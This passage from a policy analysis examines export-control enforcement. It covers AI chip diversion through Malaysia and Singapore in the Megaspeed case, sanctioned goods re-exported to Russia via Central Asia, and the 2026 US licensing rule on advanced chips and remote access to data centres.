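Sources disagree even about Megaspeed's origins. In a letter asking the Commerce Department to act, US Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called it a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Bloomberg called the parent a Chinese gaming company. C4ADS concludes more cautiously that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

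Whether a chip sale is legal can depend on who owns the buyer. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, describes US guidance of May 2026 under which sales of high-end AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a licence. Two Singapore firms could therefore order the same server for the same building, with only one sale needing a licence, and a customs officer couldn't tell which by inspecting the shipment.

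A list of shareholders might not show who benefits from the chips either. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, had pledged its entire business to Alibaba's Apex as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit, or roughly US$2.2 billion. A creditor with a claim on everything a company owns may have a lot of influence over it without owning shares, so a licensing officer would also need to see the company's loans and prepaid rental contracts.

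### Evidence in three countries

No government held all the evidence. Washington could get Nvidia's sales records, and Super Micro's order books were in the United States. Singapore had the export declarations, the company filings and the interview with Huang. The servers had gone to Malaysia, which has been checking Megaspeed's local arm under Malaysian law.

Singapore says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed through the June 2025 check. By then the Commerce Department had been investigating for at least five months, and Singapore's police for four. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Super Micro gave its police limited cooperation, so they raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025. From September they asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several more times, but by November 2026 they had received little help on the company.

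The US account is mostly about the work of US agencies. In its statement, the US Department of Justice credits the Commerce Department's monitoring with spotting suspicious activity in 2024 and describes the June check as a joint one with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The statement does not mention Singapore's requests. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that, when asked about the requests, the Justice Department pointed to its announcement of the Super Micro arrests, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply.

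The Justice Department's answer may hint at the reason. Prosecutors building a case against people at Super Micro would have been reluctant to give a foreign police force evidence that might reach the suspects. That would be understandable, but it meant Singapore did not have Super Micro's records when it closed its inquiry into Huang in February 2026, less than a month before the US arrests. No one can say whether the records would have changed the result, and they could as easily have cleared her more fully.

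The two police forces formally agreed on 24 July 2026 to cooperate on online scams, cyber-enabled fraud and money laundering, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Signing Of Memorandum Of Understanding* (2026). The agreement might cover the money laundering charges in the server cases. Less than four months later, though, Singapore was still complaining in public.

After ministers met in Washington on 12 and 13 November, Singapore and the US promised to keep talking. The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that they are now working on a mechanism to make US chip controls easier to enforce.

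The Megaspeed inquiry had enough trained officers, but they lacked a law that covers the resale or rental of chips when no one has lied, reliable information on who controlled the buyer, and records held abroad. Asking Singapore for more inspections would therefore be a mistake. A low-capacity state would have the same gaps even if a donor gave it a customs service as good as Singapore's.

The mechanism could help most with the records. The US could tell Singapore early when it starts investigating a company there, and the two governments could agree on how quickly server makers must answer police questions. They would also need a way to share evidence while a criminal case is open, when the police need it. A two-country arrangement would still leave out Malaysia, which can send someone to count the servers.

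## Central Asia and the Caucasus: re-exports to Russia after 2022

The sanctions on Russia provide evidence on thousands of products, whereas the Malaysian and Singaporean cases involve a few companies and one kind of product. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, 35 countries banned exports that had made up 36 per cent of Russia's imports by value. Most of the bans came within a few months and with little notice, so economists can compare trade in banned and permitted goods before and after them.

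According to JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve*, exports of European and American goods to Kyrgyzstan in 2022 and 2023 were almost seven times their earlier trend. Exports to Armenia were 2.6 times the trend, and those to Kazakhstan and Georgia 1.7 times. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia and Belarus in which goods cross internal borders with few checks.

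### The high-priority list

The sanctions cover goods ranging from ski suits to aircraft parts, and no customs service can give them all equal attention. The US, the EU, Japan and the UK therefore agreed on the Common High Priority List, a set of 50 six-digit tariff codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons, including microelectronics, navigation equipment and digital cameras. BIS's *Common High Priority List* sorts the codes into four tiers, the first of which covers items that are critical to precision-guided weapons and that Russia doesn't make itself.

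A tariff code appears on every customs declaration, so officers can use the list without knowing anything about missiles. The UK government has published it in Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek, Russian and Turkish, among other languages. This kind of assistance costs little, but it would be harder to copy for AI chips, because their tariff codes don't show a chip's speed. The list also has a weakness: a six-digit code covers many harmless goods, so a match is only a reason to look closer.

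### How economists infer diversion

The simplest argument that countries in Central Asia and the Caucasus re-exported goods to Russia is that they are too small to have used what they bought. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* makes this argument but acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial. An economic boom, for example, could also raise imports.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, dealt with this problem by making three comparisons at once. They compared exports to Russia or its three customs-union partners with exports to other countries, the months after the sanctions with those before, and sanctioned goods with other goods. In simplified form, their equation is:

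log(exports) = β × (sanctioned product × after sanctions × destination group) + fixed effects + error

The fixed effects are separate terms for each product in each month, each country in each month, and each pairing of product and country. The country-month terms would absorb a boom in Armenia that raised its purchases of everything, and the product-month terms would absorb a worldwide rise in laptop prices. β then measures the extra change in sanctioned goods going to one group of countries. Sanctioned and unsanctioned goods had followed similar paths before March 2022, which makes it more plausible that the sanctions caused the difference.

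They also used mirror trade data, as Juniewicz did for Malaysia, but with several years of figures from before the controls. From 2017 to 2021, EU countries' recorded exports to the three states roughly matched the imports those states recorded. A gap that opens suddenly in 2022 is much better evidence than a gap with no earlier figures for comparison, because ordinary differences in valuation and classification should have appeared in the earlier years too.

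*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) matches Russian customs records to about 72,000 banned combinations of product and country. Unlike export statistics, these records list both the country that shipped the goods and the country where they were made, so a German machine sent from Turkey shows up as German. Their coverage of trade inside the customs union is incomplete, so they miss some of the goods that reach Russia through Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Armenia.

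### How fast and how large

Exports of sanctioned goods from the EU and UK to the three customs-union states were already rising significantly faster than other exports in April 2022, and kept rising through the summer. Chupilkin and his co-authors conclude that new routes took two to four months to set up. Malaysia's chip directive took about as long, and the EU took about a year to restrict the transit of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through Russia.

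Estimates of the rerouting depend on the measure used. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) counted the products that other suppliers had replaced, and *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) extended the trade figures to 2024.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Extra Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, as a share of lost direct exports to Russia | Less than 10% |
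| Egorov and colleagues | Russian imports of sanctioned goods, to the end of 2023 | Down 55% from the sanctioning countries, down 27% from all countries |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Products for which non-sanctioning countries fully made up the loss | A third of sanctioned products, two-thirds of strategic ones |
| Ito | Direct EU exports to Russia, to 2024 | Down 73% for sanctioned goods, down 93% for high-priority ones |

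These results are compatible. The 10 per cent covers three small neighbours, while the figures from Russian customs data imply that supplies from all other countries offset about half of the loss. Emlinger and Lefebvre's result appears to be a count of products, so a minor item has the same weight as a major one.

Flows of particular goods can also be large when the total is small. For more than 450 product lines, the extra exports to the three neighbours came to over half of what Russia had lost. Exports of portable computers to these countries rose by $84 million, more than Russia had lost. If AI servers had been one line among thousands, the 10 per cent average would not have shown how large their flows were.

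Researchers disagree about where the replacements came from. Chupilkin and his co-authors attribute most of them to Chinese and Turkish exporters. Egorov and colleagues found that Russia's imports of sanctioned products from friendly countries rose by nearly 150 per cent, and that goods made in the sanctioning countries accounted for about two-thirds of the rise. Their data are better suited to the question, since an ordinary export record does not show whether a machine shipped from Turkey was made there. Much of the apparent substitution was therefore probably Western goods shipped through third countries.

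The sanctions harmed Russian firms despite widespread evasion. Firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue relative to other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20 per cent. Import prices rose 15.7 per cent in a single quarter of 2022. Judging chip controls only by the number of chips that get through could therefore understate their effect.

### Goods that never arrived

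About half of the extra exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan never appeared in those countries' customs records. Goods from Europe can travel to these countries overland through Russia, and many shipments apparently stopped there. The three researchers found that recorded imports of one group of engine parts fell from 95 per cent of recorded exports in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2022.

More or better-trained officers in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, would not have caught those shipments, because the crates never reached them. A small customs service could still have helped by confirming arrivals. If European authorities had required proof of delivery before the same buyer could order again, missing goods would have been noticed within weeks. Officials can sell false confirmations, but investigators could compare each document with the import statistics.

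The customs union seems to have been essential to the scheme. The ratio of recorded imports to exports fell by about 60 per cent for the three members, compared with about 6 per cent for neutral countries bordering the union. This is probably because goods leaving the union create a record at its outer border, while a shipper sending goods to another member can leave them in Russia without anyone noticing.

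The rest of the goods arrived and then went on to Russia. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* describes a report that found importers bring in Western electronics as civilian goods and then legally send them on. Even a well-trained local officer had no grounds to stop the goods, because Kyrgyzstan has not joined the Western sanctions and the Eurasian Economic Union has abolished inspections of trade between its members.

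### New firms, lenient ports and welcome income

Exporters could not rely on a buyer's history. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) studied individual shipments of Western-branded goods to Russia and found that much of the rerouted trade involved new combinations of product, brand and exporting country.

Banks did better at limiting these re-exports. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay for a shipment. A second bank usually confirms it, and both banks have to check their customers. The extra exports to the three neighbours were much smaller for products that traders normally buy with letters of credit. A low-capacity state gets this screening without hiring anyone, but only if the buyer needs the credit. A company that pays in advance, as Alibaba's Apex reportedly did, doesn't need a letter of credit.

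Some of the weakness was in Europe. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) concludes that national differences in enforcement allow "forum-shopping", in which traders choose the member state with the most convenient practice. It also finds that administrative capacity differs between members. If rich countries with a common control list have this problem, we should expect it in Southeast Asia, where countries have neither a common list nor a common regulator.

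Governments along the route also had reason to welcome the trade. In 2022 the extra Western exports were equivalent to 8 to 11 per cent of GDP in Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, and with Chinese and Turkish goods included, the Kyrgyz figure reached as much as 90 per cent. Most of that money went abroad to pay for the goods, but transport firms and middlemen kept a margin. The Kyrgyz economy has since grown by around 9 per cent a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU sanctions envoy arrives in Bishkek to warn Kyrgyzstan*, and analysts attribute much of the growth to trade with Russia.

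This gives the government a motive to protect the trade as a whole, but little motive to protect the military part. David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, told a briefing in Bishkek in February 2026 that the sensitive goods were only a small part of EU–Kyrgyz trade and had little economic importance for the country, as Вислоцкий reported. If so, stopping them should have done the economy little harm. Four years of inaction suggest that the government either doubted it would be punished or didn't want to offend Russia, its much larger neighbour.

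### What pressure achieved

Western governments first tried rules on their own exporters. In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and in June it extended the ban to goods with industrial uses. Fewer dual-use shipments then went missing relative to other goods, though some still did. Industrial and luxury goods did not show the same improvement. Chupilkin and his co-authors attribute the fall partly to the growing threat of secondary sanctions, penalties on people and companies in third countries that help a sanctioned state. The transit bans and this threat came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

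Kazakhstan responded earlier than Kyrgyzstan. O'Sullivan has credited it with significant steps to stop goods with military uses, and the data partly support this. Ito found unusually high Kazakh exports of dual-use goods to Russia in 2022 and 2023, but not in 2024. The improvement may not have lasted. According to Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026), the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a Washington group, reports that flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025.

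Visits and warnings did little in Kyrgyzstan. In the first ten months of 2025, its imports of sensitive goods from Europe were almost 800 per cent above the pre-war level, according to Asia-Plus' *The European Union imposes sanctions against Kyrgyzstan* (2026). The EU concluded that talks had not led to effective measures. In April 2026, when the new routes had been running for four years, it banned the export to Kyrgyzstan of computer-controlled machine tools and certain radios, which Russia can use to make missiles and drones. Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia* notes that this was the first use of a tool the EU had created in June 2023.

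Smugglers can't get around a countrywide product ban by registering a new company, as they can with a blacklist. The ban also hurts honest Kyrgyz workshops that need machine tools. The law firm Kinstellar points out that the EU based the ban on trade data, so it could repeat the analysis for any other country with a similar pattern.

The Kyrgyz government then acted more firmly. *Kyrgyzstan Sanctions Risks Reshape Business* (Ismailov, 2026) reported that the government moved to liquidate 19 more companies on 18 August 2026, and that large banks were closing the accounts of dozens of risky clients. By 20 October, 52 companies had ceased operations, another 57 were in compulsory liquidation, and state-owned banks had closed more than 240 accounts, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Sanctions Compliance*.

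These counts measure effort, like the workshop totals that assistance programmes report. Only trade figures for the second half of 2026 will show whether the goods have stopped. Still, the measures show that the state could find the companies once it wanted to.

Threats to banks seem to have worked best. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (Council of the EU, 2026) removed five financial entities from the EU's list because they had closed loopholes and ended the prohibited business, and added four others. A bank that loses access to European counterparties loses far more than it earns from a few suspicious clients. A trading company with no other business has much less to lose. Even so, the EU delisted one entity in November 2026 after it stopped the trade and gave assurances (The Brussels Times, *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*, 2026).

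Payments may now be moving out of the banks' reach. The EU says in the regulation that after it sanctioned a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, other exchanges took over its activities, and that listing exchanges one by one would probably just lead to new ones. It therefore banned dealings with every crypto provider established in Russia. According to BlackSeaNews (2026), the European Commission proposed in November to extend restrictions to the Kyrgyz crypto sector, which would need the agreement of all 27 member states.

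### Turkey, the Emirates, Hong Kong and China

Exports from China and Turkey to Russia were already above trend by mid-summer 2022, months before the transit ban. Those routes were larger than the Central Asian ones and grew alongside them. The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that pressure on Central Asia pushed the trade elsewhere.

Import totals can also overstate how much passed through each country, because they include goods that stayed there. JAMnews reports that imports of European and American goods in the first two years of the war rose by $55.5 billion in Turkey and $35.6 billion in the United Arab Emirates. Ito found no significant sign that EU exports to Turkey or India shifted towards sanctioned goods, though he did find one for high-priority goods sent to China. He calls the overall evidence of goods going out and back "nuanced but limited". His transit group includes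 Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Iran but not Kyrgyzstan or Armenia, so his result is weak evidence about those two countries, which had the largest jumps.

The EU regards the larger hubs as part of the problem. In April 2026 it tightened export restrictions on 60 entities, including some in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates. So far it has used the country-wide ban only against Kyrgyzstan, which has 7.4 million people. Using it against Turkey or China would cost European exporters far more, so the EU is likely to blacklist individual firms in large hubs and keep country-wide bans for small ones.

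### How far the lesson carries to AI chips

Many of the electronics Russia wants are cheap parts that numerous firms make and distributors resell in small lots. Leading AI chips are expensive and come from very few suppliers, which should make controls on them easier to enforce in one respect. A handful of companies know the first buyer of almost every machine, as Gigabyte did when it traced its servers to Malaysia.

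*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) finds that lost trade in specialised goods is harder to replace than lost trade in crude oil. When Western buyers cut their purchases of Russian crude by about 2 million barrels a day, sales to Asia and Oceania rose by about 1.8 million. For specialised machinery and inputs, the paper suggests that 50 to 80 per cent of lost trade is never recovered, though this is a rough range, not a direct estimate. AI chips are closer to these specialised goods than to crude oil.

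But a product with no good substitute is also more profitable to smuggle. Unit values of exports from the three customs-union states to Russia rose by about 70 per cent. Part of that rise came from a change in the mix of goods, and part covered middlemen's costs. If it were all markup, the calculation used for Malaysia implies that customs would have to seize about 41 per cent of shipments to remove the profit. Nothing in the Malaysian record is close to that rate.

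Geography makes the chip controls easier to enforce. Malaysia and Singapore have no customs union with China, so a server bound for China has to cross a customs border, where an officer could in principle stop it. Licensing offices can also refuse any route that crosses Chinese territory, which would prevent goods from being diverted there in transit.

The finding most transferable to chip controls is how quickly trade was rerouted. Thousands of traders found new routes within months, with little central planning, while the sanctioning governments took one to four years to respond. A chip rule that names five risky countries would probably face the same problem, since smugglers need only one unlisted hub with an airport.

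The largest difference is that Russia needs the parts themselves to build into missiles, while a Chinese AI company can rent chips in other countries. A fall in server shipments to China could therefore mean that the controls had worked or that customers had switched to renting, and nobody could tell which from trade data alone.

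## Licensing pressure: the Emirates in 2007 and the US chip rule of 2026

The EU banned some exports to Kyrgyzstan only after four years of diversion. A supplier can act earlier by requiring a licence for sensitive goods bound for a suspect hub, and can drop the requirement if the hub's controls improve. The United States threatened to require such licences in 2007, when its main worry was the United Arab Emirates. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips bound for five countries, and it has warned other governments of penalties if they tolerate evasion.

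### Dubai and the centrifuge parts

The centrifuge parts that the Malaysian factory made for Libya went first to Dubai, the Emirates' main trading port. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who worked with Khan, used a Dubai company, SMB Computers, as a front. Another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries, placed the order with the factory. In October 2003 the cargo ship *BBC China* was carrying some of the parts to Libya when its German owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found the parts.

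Emirati customs officers had little basis for stopping the crates in Dubai because the country had no general export control law. More capable officers might not have helped either, because enforcement relied on a tip, as it later did in Singapore. Western intelligence services had penetrated the network and knew which ship to stop.

### A threat that BIS never carried out

BIS first acted against individual companies. In June 2006 it required licences for exports to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai firm, and several related firms, which it suspected of buying electronics for roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. As with later blacklists, a trader could avoid the restriction by registering a new company.

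In February 2007 BIS requested public comments on a proposed "Country Group C" for destinations of diversion concern, to which more exports would need a licence. The criteria included a country's volume of transshipment, the weakness of its controls and its cooperation with the United States. BIS named no country, but most observers took the Emirates to be the main target. In August the Emirates passed Federal Law No. 13 of 2007, which allowed the government to restrict exports and re-exports on security and foreign policy grounds. BIS never created the group.

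The threat probably brought the law forward, though the Emirates might well have passed one within a few years anyway. The Security Council had required such a law since April 2004, but the Emirates passed one only after Washington put their trade at risk, and they did so within six months. The government also had other reasons to act in the same period. The Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran, the Emirates' neighbour, in December 2006 and widened them in March 2007. An uproar in Congress had forced the state-owned company DP World to give up its American port terminals in 2006. The Gulf states had also begun to consider nuclear power, and the Emirates signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2009, which would have been hard to get without export controls.

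Enforcement came more slowly. The cabinet did not set up the committee that administers the law until 2009. The best-known crackdown came in June 2010, when the authorities closed about 40 companies for breaking sanctions on Iran. The Security Council had tightened those sanctions weeks earlier, and Congress was completing an Iran sanctions act that revived the idea of designating destinations of diversion concern. No president appears to have made such a designation.

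The Emirates remained a diversion hub after the crackdown, and the EU's 2026 restrictions on firms that supply Russia include some there. Outside pressure seems to have produced a law and then a burst of closures, but not steady enforcement. This may be partly because Washington had the law it wanted by August 2007 and no longer had a deadline with which to press the government.

### From a worldwide licence to a list of five

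The November 2026 rule replaced a much broader plan. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies. Most other countries would each have had a fixed allowance of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US partners protested, and BIS never enforced the rule.

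A worldwide licence has a large advantage against diversion because smugglers can't move to an unlisted hub. But it burdens every honest buyer, and it would have brought BIS applications from more than a hundred countries, most of which had done nothing to cause concern.

The rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement and the classification for model weights, and restored the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that Washington considers security risks. The Emirates are in one of those groups, so they need US licences for advanced chips even though they avoided being placed in Country Group C.

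The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to these groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the five countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporting or re-exporting advanced chips to any of them, or transferring chips within one, now requires a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

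Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licences, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects strict licensing for local and other non-American operators in Singapore, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. The exemption is defensible because US investigators can reach American firms more easily. But the arrests at Super Micro in March 2026 showed that prosecutors suspect staff at American companies too.

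A government that tolerates evasion faces more possible penalties than in 2007, including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals could also be placed on the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

### How the control on remote access works

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. The House has passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would change the law itself, but the Senate has not yet passed its version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House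 Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

BIS avoided the problem by controlling the chips instead of the rental of computing power. Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will rent more computing power to restricted customers than the rule allows. The section applies to data centres in any country, not only the five.

If a Taiwanese server maker received an order for 1,000 H100s from a data centre in a country to which exports otherwise need no licence, it would have to work through several questions.

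The licence requirement applies if the seller has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the data centre will use the chips for the prohibited purpose. In US export law, this includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and a seller can't escape the requirement by deliberately not asking. An honest seller who asked and received a false answer would probably not have broken the rule, though the buyer might have.

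The customer ownership test covers companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the more than 20 countries, including China, that are under US arms embargoes. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore counts as Chinese, however many holding companies are between them.

The control applies if Chinese-owned customers will get more than 12 million TPP of computing power. If they will rent 800 of the 1,000 chips, they get about 12.7 million TPP and the seller needs a licence, but at 700 chips they get about 11.1 million and no licence is needed.

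Data centres that share resources and balance work as one system count together towards the threshold, even if they are in different places. An operator can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 chips in each of two connected buildings.

**What will the customers run?** Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, are exempt. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security than training advanced models.

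BIS reviews the applications case by case and can grant a licence. The chips remain under the control after delivery. If the data centre takes on Chinese-owned customers a year later and passes the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't remove them from the control, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

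A data centre that was already supplying such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rest of the rule took effect on publication, although some early reports applied the 90 days to all of it. Chips already on their way had a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, which would leave it four weeks to change the threshold before the licence deadline.

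BIS can refuse new chips to the operator of an existing data centre but cannot easily remove the ones already installed, so licensing pressure works mainly on companies that plan to expand. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable", so operators may challenge them in court.

### What 12 million TPP buys

TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by that gives about 760 chips. The number for other Nvidia chips depends on their speed:

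| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips at the threshold | Servers with eight chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | 330 | 42 |

The 95 H100 servers would cost $17 million to $38 million at the values Malaysian customs put on the servers it seized. Alibaba's Apex reportedly paid Megaspeed and other firms far more in advance, $4.2 billion. The largest rental contracts are therefore far above the threshold, and their operators can't plausibly say they misjudged the amount.

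Customers can still do useful work below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same TPP. A customer with 760 such chips could repeat that run in about five months. Leading models now need far more computing power, so the threshold would slow a frontier developer considerably, but it would do much less to stop a company from adapting an existing model or running one for its users.

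BIS's explanation of the rule also leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of an operator's Chinese-owned customers together, because it refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to computing power for "companies". If each customer has its own allowance, one data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese firms with 700 H100s each without a licence. If the limit covers them together, the operator must keep a running total across all of them. A single customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres, in which case no operator would see the total and BIS would have to assemble it from records in several countries.

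### Who checks the customers

The rule leaves most of the checking to companies. BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners in China and the other embargoed countries. Garekar writes that all data centres in Singapore will need to audit their clients' ownership to rule out shell companies.

The remote access control suits a low-capacity state because the host government needs neither customs officers nor a licensing office to run it. But even investigators with police powers found it hard to establish ownership at Megaspeed. A data centre in Johor would have to do the same work with a questionnaire and a subscription to a company database. It would also have to investigate customers whose payments it depends on, and some operators will not do so thoroughly.

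The recommender exemption is also hard to enforce because the same chips can rank videos and train language models. Many operators rent out whole machines and don't monitor what runs on them, often because customers insist on privacy, so they have only the customer's word that the use is exempt. Power consumption and network traffic may give some indication, since large training runs keep many chips busy together for weeks, but big recommender systems also need training.

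Chinese-owned firms that run social media and shopping services in Southeast Asia need recommender systems, so BIS had good reason to include the exemption. It is also probably the easiest part of the rule to abuse.

The licences for the five countries could help their governments more directly. An American licence would normally name the recipient and the intended use, a record that Malaysia lacks for its imports. If BIS shared its licences and the reports on exempt American firms, a Malaysian inspector could check the chips in a data centre against a list. The rule's summary doesn't mention such sharing, and the quarrel over Megaspeed's records suggests it will not happen automatically.

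### What BIS can check itself

BIS has to review the licence applications, verify a sample of the answers and investigate the false ones. It is a small agency, with a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2024, less than the price of 500 of the servers seized in October 2026. It posts roughly a dozen export control officers abroad and completes a little over a thousand end-use checks a year, which have to cover everything it controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Until recently, one officer reportedly covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

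Malaysia alone could take up much of that effort. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports 117 data centres there. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) gives 117 as the number of approved projects, so some probably do not exist yet. Visiting each site twice a year would take 234 checks, about a fifth of the worldwide total. The agency would presumably visit only the sites with the most chips, which is sensible, but smaller sites would then know that a visit was unlikely.

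Inspectors also learn less from a visit about remote access than about hardware. They can count servers and compare serial numbers in a day, but to learn who uses the servers they need the rental contracts, the customers' ownership records and logs of how many chips each customer used. BIS needs the host government's cooperation even to check the hardware, and probably few of its officers have experience reading cloud contracts.

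BIS's resources may be shrinking. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports growing opposition in both parties to proposed cuts. BIS also seems to be helping companies less while asking more of them. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties rise. An experienced American exporter can hire lawyers to make up for this, but a new data centre operator in Indonesia may never have dealt with US export law and has to start with a 132-page rule.

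The rule's origin may cause further difficulty. BIS must enforce the rule but was apparently not its main author, since its press release says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was trying to show that it was cracking down after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Political pressure of this kind can produce a rule quickly without providing the inspectors needed to enforce it.

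### The case for the rule

The best argument for the rule is that the old controls made little sense without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips. A government that forbids a Chinese firm to import 10,000 chips, but lets it rent the same chips in Johor, has done little to limit the firm's computing power. If the aim is to limit Chinese training of advanced models, the controls have to cover rentals too.

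The rule also makes use of the small number of chip suppliers, who care a great deal about keeping their right to export. A seller required to ask about a data centre's customers before shipping can prevent a problem that a transit state would find very hard to detect afterwards.

There are early signs of influence on governments as well. On 18 November, two days after the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister said data centre operators should comply, AsiaOne reported. After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, the ministry had its investment agency tell operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. A week earlier, Malaysian officials had been unsure what law Megaspeed's local arm could have broken. The instruction shows that Malaysia can act fast when it has a list of names, though nobody outside the government yet knows how many operators have obeyed.

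Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore's government could facilitate American checks on companies in the city-state, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore had already done so for the June 2025 check on Megaspeed. In the same week as Wong's statement, the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted users.

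### Cost, sovereignty and the choice of countries

The cost falls heavily on Malaysia. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment that the government approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit across 86 projects. A property consultant in Johor told him that investors had become more selective but had not left. An anonymous former manager of a data centre project in Malaysia said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That estimate comes from a single source and is probably near the pessimistic end, since many data centres host ordinary applications that the rule should affect little.

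These losses are partly intended. If Chinese demand paid for half of the new buildings, a rule that cuts off that demand will empty some of them. The objection is stronger for operators with no Chinese customers, who now have to wait for licences while their American competitors don't.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim addressed the sovereignty question in parliament on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept American conditions on chips that US companies make in Malaysia, but not a condition that stopped Chinese or other firms from investing there and producing for their own markets. He described the American condition as allowing those chips to go only to the United States. BIS's summary of the November rule, which concerns who may receive advanced chips, does not include that condition. His statement therefore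 leaves open how Malaysia would respond if Washington asked it to help enforce the remote access control against Chinese tenants.

The November rule is compatible with Singapore's refusal to enforce other countries' export controls, because the rule places its duties on companies. A conflict would arise later if Washington decided that this refusal amounted to tolerating evasion of US controls.

The choice of the five countries is the weakest part of the rule. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), an article on a little-known site, objects that BIS gives no country-by-country account of its evidence, and the objection seems fair. The public record explains Malaysia and Singapore well enough, and Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Thailand and Indonesia, but Brazil's inclusion is hard to explain from public evidence.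 BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but it also issued the rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so nobody outside the government had a chance to question the list beforehand.

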